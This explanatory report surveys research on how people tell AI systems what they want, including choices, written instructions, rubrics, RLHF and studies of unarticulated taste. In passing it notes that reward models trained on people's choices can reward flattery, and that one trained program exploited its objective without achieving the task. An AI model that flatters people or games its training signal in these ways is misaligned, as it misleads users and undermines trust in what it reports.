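# Telling AI systems what one wants: pointing at a better option, describing it in words, and combining the two

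## What are the ways of telling an AI system what one wants?

A person has to tell an AI system what they want, either by describing it or by picking it from several options. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to draft a toast for her father's retirement party. She rejects the first three drafts. Each time, the chatbot asks what to change, and she has no answer. The facts and length are right, but something is off. She accepts the fourth draft at once, though she still can't say what the other three lacked.

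Economists and philosophers have argued since the early twentieth century about how wants, words and choices are related. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, now argue about this too. A *channel* is a form in which a person conveys a preference, such as an instruction, a choice, a correction or a rating. Researchers also call it a "modality" or "feedback type". An *instruction* is a description in natural language of what the person wants, such as "make it warmer, and leave out the golf". *Pointing* means indicating one of several concrete candidates as the better one, by gesture, click or selection, without saying why. People can sometimes do this even when they can't describe what they want.

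The options a person chooses from form the *candidate set*, whether the system displays them or only assumes them. When the woman rejected the first draft, the screen showed no alternative, so she was comparing it with something she hoped to get, and a system that learns from the rejection has to guess what that was. A person's choice can depend on the set, as in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006). Erna's host offers her the last apple in the fruit basket, and she declines out of politeness. She would have taken the apple if there had also been an orange, so someone who noted only that she declined it would get her tastes wrong.

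A person's *stated preference* is what they say they want, and their *revealed preference* is what their choices imply they want. The second notion comes from the economist Paul Samuelson, who proposed in 1938 to define preference through choice, without reference to mental states. In the simplest version, a person who chooses X from a set that also contains Y counts as considering X at least as good as Y. Critics reply that a preference is a state of mind while a choice is an action, and that actions also depend on beliefs. For example, a student's choice of degree reflects what the student thinks the degree will lead to. The two notions can also be hard to separate. One can read someone's answer to "which do you prefer?" as a report on their own mind or as another piece of behaviour. A click on a comparison screen is similarly hard to classify when the person clicking has nothing at stake.

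### Which kind, and how much

A *categorical preference* is a preference for one kind of thing over another, such as a window seat over an aisle seat or a vegetarian dish over one with meat. This is not a settled technical term in economics or machine learning, and this report uses it only in this sense. A *graded preference* is about how much of some quality a person wants, such as how hot a curry should be or how loud the music should be at dinner. Many ordinary wants combine the two. Someone may want a toast to be sincere rather than comic, which is a matter of kind, and also not too sentimental, which is a matter of degree.

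Comparisons can miss graded preferences, though they don't miss a preference for window seats in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry describes a thousand cups of coffee, the first with no sugar and each later cup with one more grain than the one before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a person who compares only neighbours will never state a preference, even though they clearly prefer the first cup to the last.

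A click records only that someone chose one option over another. Clicking on the milder of two curries takes the same form as clicking on a vegetarian dish, although the first preference concerns an amount and the second a kind. The all-or-nothing form of a click is therefore no reason to think that pointing suits categorical preferences, which concern kinds. A click also doesn't show how much the person cares, and the type of preference doesn't settle this either. Someone may be nearly indifferent about having a window seat, which is a categorical preference, but unable to eat the hotter curry. Economists call a bare ranking of this sort ordinal, and a measure that also includes the size of the differences cardinal.

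Comparisons show which option a person prefers but not by how much, and how much this matters depends on how one uses them. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare, as an example, two language models on three prompts. Model B does better on two prompts, through small improvements worth 0.2 each to the person judging. Model A does better on the third by avoiding a dangerous medical error, which is worth 100. Model B therefore wins more comparisons, although model A provides more total value. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method using only comparisons, however many, can select the most preferred model in every case, because the same comparisons can fit preferences that rank the models differently.

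To fix this, the researchers asked people how much they would pay for the better response. They collected more than 25,000 of these judgements, which labellers reported took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than plain choices. A model trained on the amounts predicted the amounts in new cases with 56 per cent less error than a model trained on the choices. This comparison favours the first model, which was trained on the same kind of amounts, but the gap does suggest that the amounts contained information the choices lacked. No money changed hands, so the data recorded the strength of people's preferences only as they stated it.

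An easier option is to let people mark a candidate as "much better" or "slightly better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes a method that uses these grades and predicts them to within one level about 85 per cent of the time on new data. Nathan Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of his course on training from human feedback that labellers for early versions of Anthropic's model Claude used an eight-point scale, but that almost everyone still reduces such data to a chosen and a rejected response.

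### Comparing and rating

Comparisons are central to the field even though they leave out so much. Within alignment, the case for them goes back to *Optimizing with comparisons*, a post by the researcher Paul Christiano on his blog about AI control. Christiano imagines asking a user to rate an action *a* with a number V(*a*) between 0 and 1, and finds that this feels very hard. How good an action seems depends on what the system was capable of and what else it might have done, and a rater often has no absolute sense of either. It feels much easier to give a comparison C(*a*, *a*′), a number that is positive when the first action is better and negative when the second is.

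The appeal to what feels easy rests on an argument about rating scales. To give a system any incentive to make small improvements, raters must give different scores to actions that differ only slightly. They must also keep the scale consistent across all their judgements. These demands conflict, and any noise left in the scores directly affects the training. The problem is worst early on, when every output is bad and all the scores would cluster at the bottom of the scale.

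Comparisons can be circular. A person may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so that no option is best. Christiano handles this by treating the comparison as the payoff in a two-player game in which each player proposes an action. If training converges, it settles on a mix of actions that no rival reliably beats. He accepted this approach even when the comparison is recorded only as +1 or −1, which drops all information about the strength of the preference. This conflicts with Whitfill and Slocum less than it seems to, because the sign of the comparison is enough to find the better of two responses to one prompt. The strength starts to matter when a gain on one prompt means a loss on another.

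The evidence for the psychological half of the argument is thinner than its influence suggests. Christiano and colleagues report in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) that they found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. In their test, comparisons worked much better than scores on simulated robots, but neither did consistently better on Atari video games. A program supplied error-free scores for that test, so the result concerns how hard it is to fit numbers that vary widely in scale and is not evidence about human raters.

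In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored responses from 1 to 7, once singly and once with two responses side by side. The two sets of scores gave inconsistent orderings in 58 per cent of 500 comparisons. A suggested explanation is that people attend to different qualities when they can see a second response. The format therefore changes the answer, but this result does not show which answer to trust. Comparing responses can also be difficult. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gives the example of two long responses full of factual statements, where an annotator can easily miss the one false statement and judge by writing style instead.

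All of this contrasts comparisons with numerical ratings, not with instructions in words. So even if Christiano is entirely right, that doesn't settle whether pointing at a better option works better than describing it.

### How choices and words enter training

Developers use both methods to train language models before people use them. According to *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), comparisons and written rubrics are the two dominant kinds of feedback in the later stages of training for tasks where no one can simply check the answer.

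The method based on choices uses a *reward model*, a learned function whose score for an option predicts how well it will satisfy a person or a group. In the 2017 experiments, people watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or a video game and picked the better one. A program fitted the reward model to predict those picks, using a *choice model*, a formula for the probability that a person with given preferences picks a given option. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error toward a higher score, then adjusted the robot's behaviour, and people compared new clips. With 900 comparisons and in less than an hour, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a behaviour for which no ready-made scoring function existed. It mattered that people kept comparing new clips during training, because when the researchers gathered comparisons only at the start, a program playing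 Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and the volleys went on indefinitely. For language models, people compare pairs of responses instead of clips, and the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert objects that RLHF combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste into one number, along with any influence the layout of the labelling screen had on people's choices.

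Developers can describe what they want in words, using either written principles or a *rubric*, a list of explicit criteria. In Anthropic's version, which Fortune (2026) described when the company published a new "constitution" for Claude, the model uses written principles to critique and revise its own responses during training. In the rubric version, an evaluator, typically another language model, marks a response on each criterion, and a rule combines the marks. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives the simplest such rule, a weighted sum, which multiplies each mark by the weight of its criterion and adds the results. A developer can then see why one response beat another, which is hard to do with a reward model fitted to people's choices. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a reward model built on a rubric ranked responses much as ordinary reward models, which are trained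 on such choices, did in tests with the language models Gemma and Qwen, and less so with GPT-OSS. Close agreement is only mildly reassuring, because models trained on people's choices can reward flattery.

Lawyers in a study by Yang and colleagues recovered a known order of quality better by comparing than by scoring. Yang and colleagues still see a use for rubrics, because others can audit the result criterion by criterion. However, experts have to name the dimensions of quality in advance, which takes work and may miss what they recognise but cannot easily list.

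In practice, instructions influence which options people choose. For one robot in the 2017 experiments, the researchers asked people to prefer clips in which it was standing upright, so the instruction reached the robot through their choices. Training on these choices worked significantly better than training on choices computed from the true score. Companies do the same on a larger scale. OpenAI gave the labellers for its 2022 model InstructGPT pages of guidance on what to count as helpful, truthful and harmless. Developers can also use instructions to generate choices. In Lambert's example, they ask a model to describe the ocean, once with an added instruction to use lower-case letters and once without, and record the lower-case answer as the preferred one.

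### How they enter at the time of use

Someone using a finished system can describe what they want in a prompt, which gives instructions for the task at hand, or in custom instructions, which the system adds to every conversation. Pointing takes more varied forms. Image generators commonly show several pictures to pick from, many products have thumbs up and down buttons, and ChatGPT sometimes shows users two answers side by side under the question "Which response do you prefer?" Google runs a similar "preference voting" system in AI Studio, its site for developers.

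The woman got her toast by choosing the fourth draft, whereas these clicks are meant to help the company improve its product. A vote in AI Studio helps Google understand what "users find most helpful" as a group, and the ChatGPT screen also presents the choice as a way to make the product better. Some users resent the request. *Stupid Feature*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes having to choose between two answers that differed in practice only by a capital letter, and on other occasions between two wrong ones. Another post, *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, comes from a user who deletes the chat whenever the screen appears. The first user's click may record a preference that does not exist, and the company never receives the second user's preferences.

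A prompt contains only what its writer managed to put into words, and the woman with the toast could not put the main thing she wanted into a sentence. This raises the question of what words leave out, and for which preferences. The same question applies to choices, since her click did not show why the fourth draft was better or by how much. Most people both type a request and pick from the results, so another question is whether the two can be combined into one account of what a person wants.

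## Why are some preferences hard to put into words?

Some preferences are easy to put into words. In *Bonsai*, El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2026) gave 15 users of the social network Bluesky a tool that builds a feed of posts from a written description, and interviewed them about it. The users readily wrote down categorical preferences, such as topics, languages and types of source, and a sentence was enough to convey them. One asked for posts in Spanish only, and another for everything about US college basketball.

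The same people struggled to put other preferences into words. One user tried to describe a feed that suited their sense of humour and found it "pretty hard to do". Another wanted to get rid of posts in which someone mentioned a tool without quite advertising it, but couldn't define them. Another recalled the American judge who said he couldn't define pornography but knew it when he saw it.

These users may have been stuck for different reasons. A person may not know what drives their judgement, may lack a word that others will understand the same way, may overlook a case while writing, or may have no preference yet. A clarifying question can help someone who forgot to mention their luggage, but it's little use to someone who has no answer.

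### People don't know what drives their judgements

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. On their account, when people are asked why they like something, they give a reason that would plausibly make a person like it, rather than remembering the actual cause. Their answer is right when the actual cause is easy to notice and is the sort of cause people expect. When the cause is hard to notice or unexpected, the answer is wrong and they can't tell.

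In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, Bem and McConnell had people write essays against their own views. Those who believed they had a free choice typically moved towards the position they had argued for. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion. A control group remembered its earlier opinions accurately.

The thesis went further than the evidence. Critics objected that it never defined the processes people supposedly can't report, and a reanalysis of one experiment from Nisbett's own group found clear signs that people did have access to their reasons. The thesis is also mainly about why people like things, and much less about whether they can tell what they like. But an instruction often depends on why the person liked or disliked something. Someone who asks for a warmer draft of a toast has a theory about what was wrong with the last one,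 and if that theory is mistaken, making the toast warmer won't improve it.

Wilson later asked whether giving reasons can change a preference. In 1991 he and Jonathan Schooler had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that experts for the magazine *Consumer Reports* had already ranked. Students who only rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts, with an average correlation of 0.55, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Among students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, the average correlation was 0.11. Wilson and Schooler proposed that people settle on reasons that are easy to express and then adjust their ratings to fit. On its own, the experiment is weak evidence that describing a preference damages it, because it was small and agreement with experts is an odd measure of which jam a student enjoys.

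### What people say they value in AI answers, and what they reward

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, looked for this kind of gap in how people judge AI systems. They used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Participants first used sliders to rate how important it was to them that an AI's answers be factual, helpful, creative, safe and so on. They then wrote prompts, received answers from up to four language models, and rated each answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers seven of the attributes and 29,347 answers rated by 1,396 people.

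Length was the feature most strongly associated with high ratings, although no slider covered it. Among answers to the same prompt, an answer one standard deviation longer (a typical difference) scored 5.56 points higher. Refusals and disclaimers were associated with a 2.14-point drop. Cautious phrases made almost no difference, although people had rated the importance of safety at about 80 out of 100.

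Chen and colleagues then asked whether people who said an attribute was more important also rewarded it more. The answer depended on which of three ways they used to measure the attribute. The last column below shows how many rating points an attribute's weight gained for each standard-deviation increase in its stated importance.

| How they measured an attribute | For example, "factual and informative" | Gain in weight |
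|---|---|---|
| A feature of the text chosen to match the slider | Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | 0.00 |
| A mix of twelve text features | Features weighted by how well they predicted which answers struck people as factual | 0.33 |
| Other people's impressions of the model that wrote the answer | How factual other participants found that model | 0.85 |

People who cared about factual answers favoured models that other people found factual, but they did not favour answers full of numbers and names. The link with other people's judgements disappeared when the researchers paired each priority with the wrong attribute, so it wasn't just that some participants had a stronger preference for good models in general.

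People seem to know something about which impressions they value, which fits badly with the strongest reading of Nisbett and Wilson. But they don't report which features of a text produce those impressions. For example, longer answers seemed more factual to people, while the density of numbers and names hardly mattered. The reasons people gave for a particular choice also closely matched their impressions of the answer, but barely matched its measurable features.

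The result deserves some caution. Impressions averaged over many people are less noisy than a single word count, which would favour the last measure regardless of what people knew about themselves. The difference between the last and middle measures could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues also added the three-way comparison after writing their analysis plan. And 0.85 points is small compared with the 5.56 for length.

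Length was also the quality on which people's words matched their behaviour. In free comments after their conversations, some participants asked for shorter or longer answers. Those who asked for shorter ones gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who asked for longer ones gave it more. This held even when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations. A person's relative priorities on the sliders did not predict how they treated length. The rules for spotting requests in the comments missed around four in five of them, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The result still suggests that people can usefully describe a concrete quality once they have seen answers that got it wrong, whereas the sliders asked about abstract qualities before people had seen any answers.

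None of this personal information improved predictions much. A model with no information about the individual put 65.8 per cent of answer pairs in the right order. The most useful personal information added 0.13 percentage points, while a better general model added 1.11. People did differ in stable ways, especially in how long they liked answers to be, but half of them had held six conversations or fewer, too few to establish one person's taste.

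In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the same participants after two years. When shown their 2023 descriptions of how an AI should behave, 92 per cent still agreed with them. Yet a model whose prompt contained a written profile of the user did worse than a generic model without one. People chose the profiled model's opening answer 17.7 per cent of the time, compared with 22.0 per cent for the generic model and 31.8 per cent for a model trained on ratings that included their own. A model trained on everyone's pooled ratings did nearly as well, at 28.5 per cent.

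This result is limited evidence against describing preferences in words, because some of the profiles contained only demographic facts such as age, gender and employment, and no stated preferences. The profiles were meant to convey people's values, but they also made the models' answers shorter, and Kirk and colleagues found that this accounted for most of the drop in people's ratings.

Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LiteraryTaste*, found a similar gap in creative writing. Sixty readers filled in a survey about their favourite genres, their reasons for reading, and how much they cared about qualities such as rich characters. Each then compared a hundred pairs of passages of about 150 words. A model trained on 90 of a reader's comparisons predicted the others with 75.8 per cent accuracy, though this figure is slightly too high because the researchers kept whichever version did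 best on the test. Models that also used the survey answers were not reliably better than models that used one reader's choices alone. Here too, the choice of questions may partly explain the result. A passage of 150 words has little room for a gripping plot, so a reader who really wants one has little chance to show it.

### The word is missing, or means different things to different people

A person can know what they like but have no word for it. More often they have a word, but other people understand it differently. A *soft attribute* is a quality, such as "interesting" or "original", that depends on who is judging and that no one has recorded as a fact about the item. *Let Me Clarify* (Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) defines the *softness* of a description as the extent to which it allows several valid interpretations. If someone asks for original essays, they might mean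 new ideas, an unusual style or an unusual structure, and a system has to pick one interpretation before it can rank the essays.

To test the definition, the researchers assembled 50 descriptions of qualities that a school essay might have, ranging from specific ones, such as having an introduction, a body and a conclusion, to loose ones, such as "the ideas should be well argued". Each of 62 participants explained how they would interpret or measure ten of the descriptions, then rated the softness of ten others. Descriptions rated softer tended to have a greater number of distinct interpretations, with a correlation of 0.73. Participants often disagreed about how soft a description was. The two people who sorted the interpretations into groups agreed much more on the number of groups than on what belonged in each.

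One remedy is to ask people what they mean. In scripted dialogues where each reply made the description more specific, ratings of softness fell by almost two points on a five-point scale. Holter and colleagues then built Attrify, a system that asks people about the qualities they value and turns each into a small program that scores essays. It does not write a program while an automatic estimate of softness is high. In real conversations with 32 people, the estimate rose after 46 per cent of replies and fell after 48 per cent.

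One participant first asked for strong reasoning, then explained that this required empirical evidence, credible peer-reviewed sources and integration of the findings. The estimate rose from 39 to 62 out of 100. The participant had told the system much more about what they wanted, but each new requirement added a phrase to interpret, such as "credible" or "integration". More detail can make a description more specific for a human reader and still leave a programmer with more decisions to make.

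People's reactions were mixed. An ordinary chat system, used for comparison, helped one participant by breaking "voice" into parts such as sensory details and vulnerability. Another, whom Attrify kept asking how to tell that an essay is good, felt they had come up against "its fundamental absence of taste". Questionnaires showed no significant difference between the two systems. Participants accepted about nine in ten of the programs they were offered, but this is weak evidence of success because they had evidently agreed to definitions without checking what those definitions measured. Many of the programs simply counted words from a fixed list, and 38 per cent gave a score of zero to more than half the essays in a sample.

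### The instruction leaves out cases its writer did not foresee

Suppose a man asks an AI agent to book the cheapest flight to Lisbon. The agent finds one that leaves at five in the morning, requires two changes of plane and doesn't allow a suitcase. He immediately objects to all of this and can say exactly why. He didn't think to mention departure times because the flights he had in mind when he wrote the instruction all left at reasonable hours.

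People who write instructions mention the few things they are thinking about and rely on the reader to handle the rest sensibly. A human travel agent asked for the cheapest trip would guess that the customer wants to bring a suitcase. A system that takes the request literally will accept any amount of inconvenience to save a euro. The gaps in an instruction therefore matter more as the system gets better at finding extreme options.

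One Bluesky user had muted 30 keywords to keep politics out of their feed, but political posts still got through, because a keyword list only catches wordings that its author anticipated. With El Malki and colleagues' tool, the same user described the goal instead, and was pleased to see researchers' posts about their research but not about politics. A language model can apply a description to cases its writer never considered, though it doesn't always do so correctly. When seven annotators checked posts from 14 of the tool's feeds against the users' written instructions, they judged 16 per cent irrelevant and said that another 7 per cent should have been excluded.

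The system can also ask about what the instruction omits. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, tested this with simulated shoppers whose opening requests were incomplete but who could answer any question about the clothes, film or book they wanted. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could question each shopper over five turns and then recommend five items. The shopper picked one, and it was the right item 57.0 per cent of the time. At least for the best models, the main obstacle was that they didn't ask about enough of the shopper's preferences, rather than the search itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 94.3 per cent when it received the full list of preferences at the start. In the researchers' main tests, a fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked shoppers to confirm something they had already said. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may ask better questions.

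### The preference doesn't exist until the person sees options

A preference may also be hard to put into words because the person hasn't formed it yet. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. His best-known evidence, from experiments with Sarah Lichtenstein, concerns pairs of bets in which one offers a good chance of a modest prize and the other a small chance of a large one. Many people choose the safer bet but, when asked to price each, put a higher price on the riskier one. If they had a settled preference, they should favor the same bet both times. Instead, the chance of winning seems to matter more when people choose, and the size of the prize when they name a price.

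On this view, a person's instructions can conflict with their choices without one being the true preference and the other a distortion of it. This view would also help explain why annotators' answers in *Peering Through Preferences* changed with the format of the question.

A milder version of this idea is that people need to learn something before they can form a view. Holter and colleagues cite earlier research in which users of tools for writing evaluation criteria revised their criteria as they inspected outputs. Saracay and colleagues make the milder version precise by borrowing a classification of product features from economics. Shoppers can state a preference about a *search feature*, such as price or size, as soon as someone asks. For an *experience feature*, they need to see examples first. For a *credence feature*, they need knowledge that examples don't supply, such as how the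 fabrics viscose and lyocell differ.

The researchers checked this with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. A program asked each of them about ten features, such as neckline and material. They could answer, ask for examples, or ask for an explanation. Nobody answered all ten questions directly, and 44 per cent of participants used all three responses. People went on to state a preference 85 per cent of the time after seeing examples and 75 per cent of the time after explanations. The features people needed help with varied from person to person, except that everyone treated the gender of the sweater the same way.

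Saracay and colleagues' results are decent evidence that people often can't answer a question about their own preferences until they've seen examples, but weaker evidence that they then form real preferences. The researchers counted any non-empty answer as a preference, and a participant who has just asked for examples may feel obliged to say something. Nobody bought a sweater, and the researchers didn't check later whether the answers had lasted.

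In tests with simulated shoppers, and assuming the classification is right, GPT-5.2's success fell from 57.0 to 27.7 per cent when some features required examples or explanations. None of the five models tested got above 56 per cent in any of the three product areas, and none helped shoppers form more than 54 per cent of the preferences relevant to the item. The models asked many questions and showed many items, but didn't volunteer explanations of technical features. Their item descriptions also gave little detail and often repeated features the shopper had already mentioned. When the researchers replaced these descriptions with complete ones, the smaller GPT-4.1 mini's success rose from 36 to 46 per cent.

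Shoppers sometimes passed over the right item even when an agent found it. In clothing, GPT-5.2 included the right item among its five recommendations 65 per cent of the time, but shoppers picked it only 56 per cent of the time. This is partly because a shopper who has never thought about a feature can't use it to tell two similar items apart. Pointing therefore has the same weakness as describing here, since someone who doesn't know what lyocell is can't ask for it or reliably choose it from a row of pictures.

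Although their preferences are described as constructed, each of these shoppers has a fixed target, an item that a real customer bought or rated highly. The conversation only makes the shopper aware of more of the item's features. This setup fits someone who would recognise the right boots after a short lesson on soles, but not the people who priced Slovic's bets, who had no hidden answer to find. For people like them, an agent's choice of examples also helps shape what they will want.

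### What a better writer could overcome

Omissions, such as forgetting to mention the suitcase, are the easiest of these failures to fix. An experienced writer keeps a list of what went wrong last time, and a good assistant asks about missing details. The list never covers everything, but what it misses tends to be rarer. Skill also helps with ambiguous words, since a careful writer can replace "original" with two or three plainer requirements. The conversations with Attrify suggest a limit, because those requirements can contain ambiguous words too. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) uses 317 million judgements of creative work to measure how much of people's shared taste written criteria can capture.

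People can't report an influence on their choices that they haven't noticed, however good they are with words, but someone else who has seen those choices may be able to describe it. Chen and colleagues found by analysing ratings that raters favoured longer answers, a preference that takes only a few words to state. An AI model may also be able to write the description. In one of Chung and colleagues' tests, a language model wrote a profile of each reader's taste from 90 of their choices, and the profile helped a model predict the reader's further choices better than five raw examples did.

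A few of the Bluesky users didn't want to put their preferences in writing, so being better at writing wouldn't have helped them. One wanted to see less about a political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write that down when others had to live through it. Another felt bad about writing explicit rules for which news to see, though they admitted they were always creating an echo chamber anyway.

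If someone hasn't formed a preference yet, better writing can't help, and it may do harm if it turns a guess into a firm requirement. They first need examples, an explanation, or both. They may then be able to write a good instruction.

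## How much of what people prefer can be written down?

The woman with the toast couldn't say what she wanted, but a better writer who had studied her past choices might have been able to describe it. Whether adequate words exist at all is a separate question, and it is easiest to study for tastes that many people share, because those provide enough choices to learn from.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues took this approach in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, using 2.8 million texts from seven fields, including software, fiction and humour. They collected 317 million judgements that people had already made, such as whether a conference accepted a paper or how many upvotes a joke received, and turned them into 42 prediction tasks.

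### Three ways to predict a choice

The researchers built three kinds of predictor. The first uses only programs, which can check whether code passes its tests or how long a story is. The second adds a rubric with criteria such as "micro-tension keeps pages turning". An AI judge marks each criterion, and a learned formula weights them. The third is a language model trained on the texts and people's choices, without any stated criteria.

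A predictor's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly drawn chosen text above a randomly drawn unchosen one, so guessing scores 0.5. For upvotes on stories in a Reddit writing forum, the written criteria scored 0.665 and the trained model 0.792. The criteria were therefore 0.165 above guessing and the trained model 0.292, which means the criteria captured 57 per cent of what the trained model could predict. The other 43 per cent is the *articulability gap*, the part of a shared preference that a model trained on people's choices can predict but written criteria cannot. In general:

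gap = 1 − (criteria score − 0.5) / (trained model's score − 0.5)

The share of preferences that can be written down is measured against what the trained model can predict. That is less than everything people want, since nobody can recover one reader's private taste from an upvote total.

Information theory gives a reason to expect a gap. Under a result called the data-processing inequality, processing data cannot add information about whatever produced it. If someone writes criteria using only a record of people's choices, the criteria may lose some of the record's information about their taste but can't add any. A program is a kind of text, so it can't carry more information than text in general can.

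This argument limits how much text can capture, but it doesn't show that text must capture less than that limit, since a complete list of the choices is also a text and loses nothing. The experiment measures how much a usable list of criteria leaves out. The inequality also doesn't guarantee that a particular trained model will outperform a particular judge, because the judge has knowledge from its own training. On a best-of list of short fiction, the criteria did slightly better than the trained model.

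### Where the gaps are largest

The table gives the gaps for the nineteen tasks that Spangher and colleagues compared field by field.

| Field | Tasks | Average gap | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic peer review | 3 | 39% | 36–42% |
| Fiction | 2 | 39% | 34–43% |
| Humour | 3 | 15% | 13–19% |
| Software | 4 | 14% | 8–28% |
| Public comments on US regulations | 2 | 14% | 12–15% |
| Mathematics | 4 | 12% | 5–26% |
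| Press releases | 1 | 11% | – |

Even in mathematics, people choose among answers for more than correctness. Programs that checked whether an answer was correct predicted which one the asker would accept little better than guessing would.

The paper's introduction groups humour with fiction and peer review as fields where less can be put into words, then calls humour highly articulable, which seems to conflict. The detailed results support the second description. Across five humour tasks, written criteria captured a median of 85 per cent of the predictable preference, while programs captured only 30 per cent. An AI judge can apply a criterion such as misdirection before the punchline, but it's hard to write a program that does. The lowest of the five figures for written criteria, about 68 per cent, comes from a task that pooled moderators' decisions from five forums.

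Gaps also tended to be wider when more people took part in the judgement, with a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks. Experts' selections had the smallest gaps and community votes the largest. In peer review, for example, criteria captured 64 per cent of the predictable preference for which papers a conference highlighted, but 58 per cent for citations. Spangher and colleagues connect this pattern to the sociologist Harry Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, which a group holds through shared practice and never fully states.

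The correlation only weakly supports that idea. The number of judges mostly reflects whether experts or a crowd decided, and those decisions differ in other ways too. Editors, unlike people who upvote, may have to defend their choices, which favours reasons that can be stated. A crowd may also contain several groups, each with standards that someone could write down. When the researchers predicted which posts moderators would remove from four forums, one set of weights for all four scored 0.606. Separate weights for each forum, using the same criteria, scored between 0.70 and 0.84. Separate weights didn't help in eight other tasks, so differences between groups explain at most some of the gaps.

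### Would better criteria close the gap?

A rubric can miss something because nobody has thought to include it. Spangher and colleagues used several automated methods to find criteria. In one, a language model is given texts along with people's choices and proposes criteria that might explain those choices. It is then given the cases where the criteria were wrong and proposes more. For the Reddit stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the score from 0.607 to 0.665, and the score had almost stopped rising by the end.

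To estimate the value of criteria they hadn't found, the researchers borrowed *capture-recapture*, a method ecologists use to estimate how many animals they have missed. If most of the animals in today's traps already carry yesterday's tags, few remain uncaught. Here, the share of proposals in the last round that were new, μ, stands in for the untagged animals. If the search has improved the score by G, the estimated limit on what remains is:

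remaining value ≤ G × μ / (1 − μ)

For the stories, G was 0.015 and μ was 0.367, which gives about 0.009. The formula assumes that a search finds the most valuable criteria first, so it can't rule out a rare but very valuable criterion. For the stories, though, a single missing criterion would have to be worth at least 22 times as much as the best round of the search.

The estimate is less reliable than the main text suggests. The researchers tested it by cutting searches short and checking whether later gains stayed within the limit. The main text reports that they did at all 30 cut-off points, but the detailed results show 18 clear successes, with most failures early in a search. In a harder test, adding criteria found by other published methods raised the story score by 0.038, about four times the supposed limit, and the gain exceeded the limit on ten of thirteen tasks. The formula seems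 to estimate what the same search would find if it continued, which is less than what a different search could find.

The researchers then combined all the criteria and added the estimated remainder. This cut the average gap on the thirteen tasks from 38 to 21 per cent. It eliminated the gap for the BBC's most-read articles, but about 27 per cent remained for the stories and 31 per cent for citations. No expert wrote a rubric by hand for any of these tests, so an experienced editor might still do better.

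The AI judge might also be applying good criteria badly. Combining seven judges added at most 0.005 to the score on the two tasks where the researchers tried it. Rewriting the main judge's instructions helped more in predicting which papers a conference accepted, raising the score from 0.642 to 0.694, but the trained model scored 0.777. A more basic problem is that the judge reads one text at a time. It labelled 99 per cent of jokes "cheap or overused" because it had no collection to compare them with. Giving the criteria-based predictor information about how often people had cited similar papers closed 46 per cent of the citation gap. That part of the preference concerned how a paper related to other papers, so no list of qualities to look for in a single abstract would have captured it.

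A prompt in words may capture more than the criteria did. When the researchers asked the judge directly whether a paper would be highly cited, without giving it any criteria, its answers scored 0.835, compared with 0.724 for the criteria. A short question can draw on much of what the reader already knows, although the judge may simply have recognised famous papers. On the stories, the direct question did worse than the criteria.

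In the other test, an AI model described each story in 60 words without knowing how many upvotes it had received. A model trained on these descriptions and the upvotes scored 0.771, compared with 0.802 for one trained on the stories themselves. The descriptions kept 77 per cent of the story-trained model's advantage over the criteria. This suggests that most of what readers respond to in a story can be put into words. But nobody had written down which descriptions readers would like, so the model still had to learn that from people's choices.

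The third possible explanation is that the trained model relies on cues that have nothing to do with quality, such as a story's posting time. Spangher and colleagues looked for such cues by scrambling texts, comparing items that shared a suspicious feature, and asking an AI model whether each feature reflected the quality of the work. After they removed the influence of 70 such features, the trained model's score on the stories fell from 0.792 to 0.737, which was still higher than the criteria's score. But the trained model still beat the criteria in only three of thirteen tasks after this strict treatment. The researchers consider the other ten uninformative, because removing the effect of length, for example, also removes real differences in quality if better stories tend to be longer. That is a fair reason not to treat the gaps in those tasks as disproved, but it doesn't confirm them.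 Timing alone predicted story upvotes better than the trained model, and comparing only stories posted at a similar time shrank the gap between the trained model and the criteria by about 30 per cent.

The evidence for a real gap is therefore good for story upvotes and citations, but much weaker elsewhere. Even for those two, the gap is between a trained model and the criteria that automated searches have found so far, and Spangher and colleagues say they haven't shown that it is tacit knowledge. Two people who read texts with large gaps could often name what the criteria had missed, such as a twist or a new idea, but struggled to define it further.

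### Extracting principles from comparisons

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) tries to recover the principles behind people's choices between chatbot answers. This reverses the method in which developers write principles and a model learns to follow them. A language model compares pairs of answers and suggests principles that would explain each choice. The program groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, and tests which ones predict people's choices. The result is a short "constitution", judged by how many of the original choices an AI model can reproduce by following it.

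*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three public datasets with six language models. On comparisons set aside for testing, the principles reproduced 64.5 per cent of choices on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. An improved version, which rewrites weak principles using the cases they got wrong, reached 65.5 per cent.

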